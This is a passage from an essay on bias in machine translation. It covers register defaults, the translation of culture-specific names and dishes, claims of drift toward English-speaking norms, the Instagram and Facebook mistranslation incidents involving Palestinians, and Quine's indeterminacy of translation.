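The choice of test data can also hide differences between regional varieties. Hovy and colleagues used American reviews rather than British ones, and the original French and Spanish versions of CoCoA-MT came from France and Spain. A good result on either test is weak evidence of how well a system handles Scottish English or Mexican Spanish.

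### Is a neutral style good enough?

Many users wouldn't mind if a translation lost a dialect. Someone reading foreign news or a washing machine manual wants clear standard language, and Merx and colleagues' results support this. They gave Gemma 3 27B instructions about audience and tone, and an LLM judge scored out of 100 how well the translations suited that audience and tone. For social media, the instructions raised scores by 20 to 26 points in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian. For news, the change was between −1 and +2. The judge saw the instructions, which could have inflated the gains, but that wouldn't explain why scores for news barely changed.

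There is also a good argument for being formal when in doubt. Let p be the probability that formal address is right, and suppose that being too casual does w times as much harm as being too formal. Formal address is then the better default if

wp > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + w)

If rudeness is four times as bad as coldness, a translator should be formal whenever the chance that formality is right exceeds 20%. Unlike a masculine default, defaulting to formality doesn't favor one group of people over another, and excessive politeness does a stranger little harm.

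Defending a default register as neutral fails when the language has no neutral form. The German formal "you", *Sie*, is safe for a bank's customers, but from a close friend it is insulting and may sound angry. The defense also can't justify the defaults that systems actually had, since the Italian ones were casual even in customer service. A formality menu like DeepL's helps only users who know which level they need.

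A translation that changes the style of the original also fails when readers have to judge that style. In a novel, a character's dialect may show that she is pretending to belong to another class. In court, a witness whose everyday speech becomes formal may seem better educated or less sincere than she is. And if a translation turns a teenager's text message "I'm gonna kill him" into the equivalent of "I intend to kill him", a police officer could mistake a joke for a plan.

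## Cultural bias

A translation with the right gender and register can still misrepresent a culture. Cultural bias is a systematic lean in how a translator handles things that belong to one culture more than another. The translator may call a culture's dishes, titles and customs by names other than the ones people actually use. It may replace the cultural assumptions that the source text takes for granted with another culture's. It may also describe a group of people in hostile or politically loaded words that the author never used.

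### Dishes, titles and names

In Italy, the novel *The Catcher in the Rye* is titled *Il giovane Holden*, "Young Holden". A translator who turns the Italian title into English word for word gives the reader the title of a book that doesn't exist. The translator has to know the English title already, because careful reading of the Italian won't reveal it.

*Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called XC-Translate. The researchers searched Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, for things whose English names had little in common with their French, German, Italian and Spanish names. Translators then put short English questions about these things into ten languages, about 5,000 per language. A machine translation passes if it contains a name that native speakers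 accepted.

A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 25.3% of the names right, and the older translation model NLLB-200 got 17.9%. GPT-4's results ranged from 36.4% in Turkish to 5.4% in Thai. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose hard names, so they don't measure how well GPT-4 translates names in general.

Looking up names makes their translation much more accurate. Conia and colleagues built a system that searches Wikidata for up to three entries that fit the sentence, adds their names in both languages to the source text, and then translates it. Using NLLB-200, the system translated 41.1% of names correctly, and in Thai the figure rose from 1.8% to 39.6%. The search ranked the right entry first 86% of the time, so many of the remaining errors occurred even though the correct name was in the input.

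The test then became a task at SemEval, a yearly contest in language technology. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system got 89.1% of the names right when the organizers told it which Wikidata entry each question was about. The best system without that help got 77.1%, and one GPT-based system that looked nothing up got 46.7%. *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation* (Xu, 2025) reports gains of up to 63 percentage points from using Wikidata.

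Even the systems with the right entry failed on about a tenth of the names. Sometimes they ignored a name that looked nothing like the original and translated the original word for word instead, and sometimes they couldn't fit the name into the grammar of the sentence. A developer who checked only general quality would have missed most of the differences in how well the systems translated names. Two of the systems scored 91.8 and 91.7 on COMET, a standard quality metric, but one got 77.1% of the names right and the other 45.3%.

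Many dishes and customs, unlike famous novels, have no name in most languages. In *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 6,948 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, that mention culture-specific items from 235 countries and regions. Each sentence appears in English and one of six other languages. Wikidata had established translations for 730 of the 794 items in the Chinese set, but for only 66 of the 695 in the Telugu set.

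Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 different kinds of help with translating into Chinese. They scored how closely its output matched the accepted names, from 0 to 100, and measured how often GPT-4o judged its translation of the item easier to understand than a human translator's.

| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Match with accepted names | Easier than the human version | Easier, items with no established translation |
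|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 66.2 | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Established Chinese names | 84.0 | 35.6% | – |
| Explanations from Wikipedia | 67.1 | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Explanations it wrote itself | 67.7 | 36.7% | 36.5% |

The large gain from supplying established names shows that the model can use a dictionary, since the score is based on those same names. The evidence that Wikipedia explanations help with items that have no translation is much weaker. The Chinese set had only 64 such items, so the rise from 31.7% to 41.3% amounts to about six sentences and could easily be due to chance.

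Models also don't always apply their cultural knowledge when they translate. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about how to translate cultural items in sentences from classic novels, then had them translate the sentences. Qwen2.5-72B's translations averaged 5.11 out of 7 for accuracy when it had answered every question about a sentence correctly and 4.52 when it hadn't. But models still translated some sentences poorly after answering the questions correctly.

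Newer models did not clearly do better in that test. Grok-4.1, one of the newest, averaged 5.18 overall, compared with 5.14 for GPT-4 and 4.50 for Google Translate. GPT-5-nano gave the scores, and its rankings agreed only moderately with people's, so the small gap between Grok-4.1 and GPT-4 is not evidence that Grok-4.1 is better.

LLMs seem to translate customs less well than objects. For *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), Wang and Di had eight LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, translate 500 passages of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese. Sixteen students and professors scored these and human translations out of 5 without knowing which were which. The models averaged 3.87 on food, clothing and other objects, 3.47 on idioms and proverbs, and 3.40 on customs and social relations, where they often got honorifics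 wrong. Their overall average was 3.64, and the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 3.89.

The published human translation scored 4.27. It was a demanding comparison because its translator, Ito Sohei, had worked on the novel for nearly 50 years and revised his version four times, which is more attention than most professional translations would get.

Most of these results show that systems make errors, but not that the errors favor one culture over another. To demonstrate cultural bias by the standard of accuracy, researchers would have to find that systems do worse on things from one culture than on equally well-documented things from another. XC-Translate is poorly suited to this because it includes only things that already have names in English and four other European languages, which would exclude a festival known only in one district of Telangana, in southern India.

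### Do translations drift toward English-speaking norms?

The evidence that LLMs absorb American values is stronger than the evidence that they introduce those values into the texts they translate. Tenzer and colleagues cite studies in which GPT models answered questions about values much as Americans do and less like people in non-Western countries, which is unsurprising given how much of their training text is English. But Tenzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether LLMs apply their cultural knowledge when they translate. A model whose survey answers favor independence might still faithfully translate a Japanese essay about duty to one's parents.

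Yuan and colleagues invented an example of a cultural shift. The Chinese sentence means "She is playing the pipa", a kind of lute, and the bad translation is "She is picking at her banjo." Han, Li and colleagues (2026) would call this mis-substitution, one of seven types of cultural error they distinguish in *From Words to Worlds*. Another is neutralization, which here might turn the pipa into "a stringed instrument". Both translations are fluent, so quality metrics often miss the error. Across Han and colleagues' Chinese–English examples, the metric COMET had a correlation of only 0.45 with people's judgments of whether the cultural expression was correct.

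Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring cultural bias directly in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, a study of how well translation preserves style. They took online messages that native speakers had rated for politeness, intimacy or formality, trained a separate program for each language to give such ratings, and compared each message's rating before and after translation. Google Translate preserved style best, with an average correlation of 0.58, and GPT-4 was close behind. Both did worst when translating into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, which the researchers call an Anglocentric bias.

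The translations also varied less in politeness than native writing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.20 for messages written in Japanese and 0.09 for English messages translated into Japanese. Almost none of the translations were very rude or very polite.

Blandness isn't specifically English or American, though, and a translator that flattened everyone's style would produce the same result. The result may also come partly from the rating programs, which were trained only on native text and could misjudge translations, as the gender classifiers of Hovy and colleagues may have.

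Some evidence shows models adapting text to the target culture rather than to American culture. One of Wang and Di's passages describes someone as a *xiāng bōbo*, a fragrant hot bun, meaning a person everyone wants. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both replaced this with the Japanese idiom *hipparidako*, which has the same meaning but literally refers to an octopus stretched out to dry. Wang and Di found that all eight models preferred this kind of adaptation.

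Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found that LLMs stay close to the source by default. They compared each model's ordinary translations with two other sets, one it wrote when told to preserve the original meaning and one it wrote when told to sound natural to local readers. For most models, the ordinary translations were more like the meaning-preserving set. Both findings can be true, because a model can follow the source closely in most of a sentence and still replace an idiom. Neither finding shows a consistent pull toward English-speaking culture.

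The case for a pull toward English is therefore far weaker than the case for a masculine default. Researchers studying gender can compare their results with employment figures, but no such figures exist for how American a translated wedding or family argument should be. A good test would use two languages other than English, such as Chinese and Japanese, and count how often a model replaces a local detail with something from American or British life. The octopus would count as evidence against such a pull.

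### "Terrorists" and "attack them"

In October 2023, Instagram users discovered that the app's "See translation" button could insert the word "terrorist" into translations of Palestinian profiles. 404 Media reported a test by a user whose profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Instagram translated this into English as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." When he tried the Arabic phrase alone, Instagram translated it as "Thank God."

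Instagram's owner, Meta, apologized and told the BBC that it had fixed a problem "that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations," according to AllSides' *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* (2023). Six days after first asking about the error, 404 Media reported that Meta still hadn't explained the cause.

In the user's test, the Arabic phrase alone did not trigger the error, so the word "Palestinian", the flag or their combination with the phrase must have done so. The system had probably learned from text in which "Palestinian" and "terrorist" often appear together, but outsiders can't confirm this. They could have found out more by trying the same profile with other nationalities and flags before Meta fixed the error.

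Critics connect the error to Meta's wider treatment of Palestinians. The Middle East Institute says that Meta normally required its moderation software to be 80% certain before removing an inflammatory comment, but lowered this threshold to 25% for Palestine. That is a serious complaint about moderation, but it doesn't explain the translation error.

In the other incident, in October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, with a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement where he worked. Facebook translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that the police confirmed they had mistakenly arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and then released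 him. They did not confirm the other details, which come from the newspaper Haaretz. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes Haaretz as reporting that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

Nobody has publicly established the cause of the mistranslation. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* reports that Arabic speakers told Haaretz the greeting resembled the verb "to hurt" when Facebook transliterated it into English letters. Language Log calls that description puzzling, and it is unclear why a system translating Arabic into Hebrew would need English letters. Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation that August, but the timing doesn't prove a connection. Facebook apologized and said it had taken steps to address the error.

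The Instagram error is better evidence of bias than the Facebook one because anyone who entered the same profile could get a hostile translation, whereas a single mistranslated greeting could be a random error. If Facebook's system had turned harmless Arabic into threats more often than harmless Hebrew, it would have been biased by the standard of accuracy, but the news reports don't include that comparison. The arrest also depended on the police, who could have asked someone who reads Arabic to check the translation.

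### Familiar or foreign?

Both of those errors had an obvious correction, but other translations are politically loaded whichever words the translator picks. The Argentine slogan "Las Malvinas son argentinas" refers to the Falklands. "The Falklands are Argentine" uses the normal English name, but this is also the British name, which the speaker avoided. "The Malvinas are Argentine" keeps the speaker's name, but in English it can sound as if the translator has taken Argentina's side. The United Nations uses both names but still has to choose their order, writing "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English documents and "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)" in Spanish ones.

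Ordinary cultural details present a similar choice. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the translation theorist Lawrence Venuti distinguished between domestication, which adapts a text to what its new readers know, and foreignization, which keeps its foreignness visible. One of Yao and colleagues' sentences is "Just like polenta concia in Italy, it is eaten as a main dish." Polenta is a porridge of boiled cornmeal, and polenta concia has cheese in it. They collected these Chinese translations of the name:

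| Translator | Chinese translation | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, given only the sentence | polenta concia | The dish is foreign |
| GPT-3.5, given the established name | *bōlúntǎ* | Roughly how "polenta" sounds |
| Human translator | corn porridge | What kind of food it is |
| GPT-3.5, given an explanation | cheese corn porridge | What is in it |

Keeping the Italian name, or imitating its sound, foreignizes the sentence. A reader could order the dish in Italy but wouldn't know what it was. Translating the name as "corn porridge" domesticates the sentence. The reader understands at once, but may picture an ordinary Chinese breakfast and wonder why anyone would eat it as a main dish.

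Both GPT-4o and a human judge preferred "cheese corn porridge" to the human translation, and both gave lower ratings to the versions that kept the Italian name or transliterated it. They had been told to judge which version was easier to understand, a standard that favors domestication. The Italian name might have done better if they had been asked which version taught the reader most about Italian food.

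Venuti objected to domestication, especially in translations into English. He argued that smooth English makes foreign authors seem to share their readers' values and hides the translator's choices. He considered foreignization just as partial, though its partiality is less hidden. Foreignization can also be the wrong choice for practical reasons. For example, a reader with a milk allergy may not realize from an untranslated name that a food contains cheese.

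An obvious compromise is to keep the foreign detail and explain it. Ito translated the fragrant bun as the Japanese for "piping-hot bun" and added in parentheses that it means a popular person. Wang and Di praise this solution, but a rule against adding anything to the source would forbid it. Han and colleagues count explanations that go beyond the source as errors.

Even experts disagree about how good a translation is. Students gave Ito's translation 3.70 out of 5 for readability, lower than they gave some of the machine translations, while professors gave it 4.52. In interviews, the students said they valued easy reading, and the professors wanted language that suited an old novel. Chinese judges cared more about fidelity to Chinese culture, and Japanese judges about what seemed appropriate in Japanese. A translator with one fixed policy will therefore depart from what some readers want,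 though one that knows the purpose of the text can often find a version that suits that purpose.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine had a more radical reason to doubt that there is one correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and any of the three meanings could fit the answer if that phrase were translated differently.

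His argument for the indeterminacy of translation runs roughly as follows:

1. The only evidence about what words mean is how people use them and react to them.
2. Several complete translation manuals could fit all of that evidence and still contradict each other.
3. No further fact makes one of those manuals the right one.
4. So there is no single correct translation.

Noam Chomsky pressed the main objection, which is to the third premise. Evidence never completely settles a scientific theory either, yet physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. The linguist may just not know which manual is right. Quine answered that translation is different, because the choice between manuals would stay open even if we knew every physical fact. That reply persuades only people who already accept that facts about meaning would have to show up in behavior or physics as he required.

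Even if Quine was right, that wouldn't make every translation biased. Indeterminacy means that several translations fit the evidence equally well, while bias is a systematic departure from a standard. Choosing "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" doesn't mislead or disadvantage anyone. The choice would be biased only under a definition as broad as Johnson's, in which bias is whatever settles a choice that the evidence leaves open, and that bias would be harmless.

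Quine's argument also doesn't explain the Finnish doctor, since the missing fact is the doctor's gender, not the meaning of *hän*. It doesn't excuse bad translations either, because every acceptable translation manual has to fit the way people speak. Arabic speakers greet each other with "good morning", and no manual that fits this would translate the phrase as "attack them".
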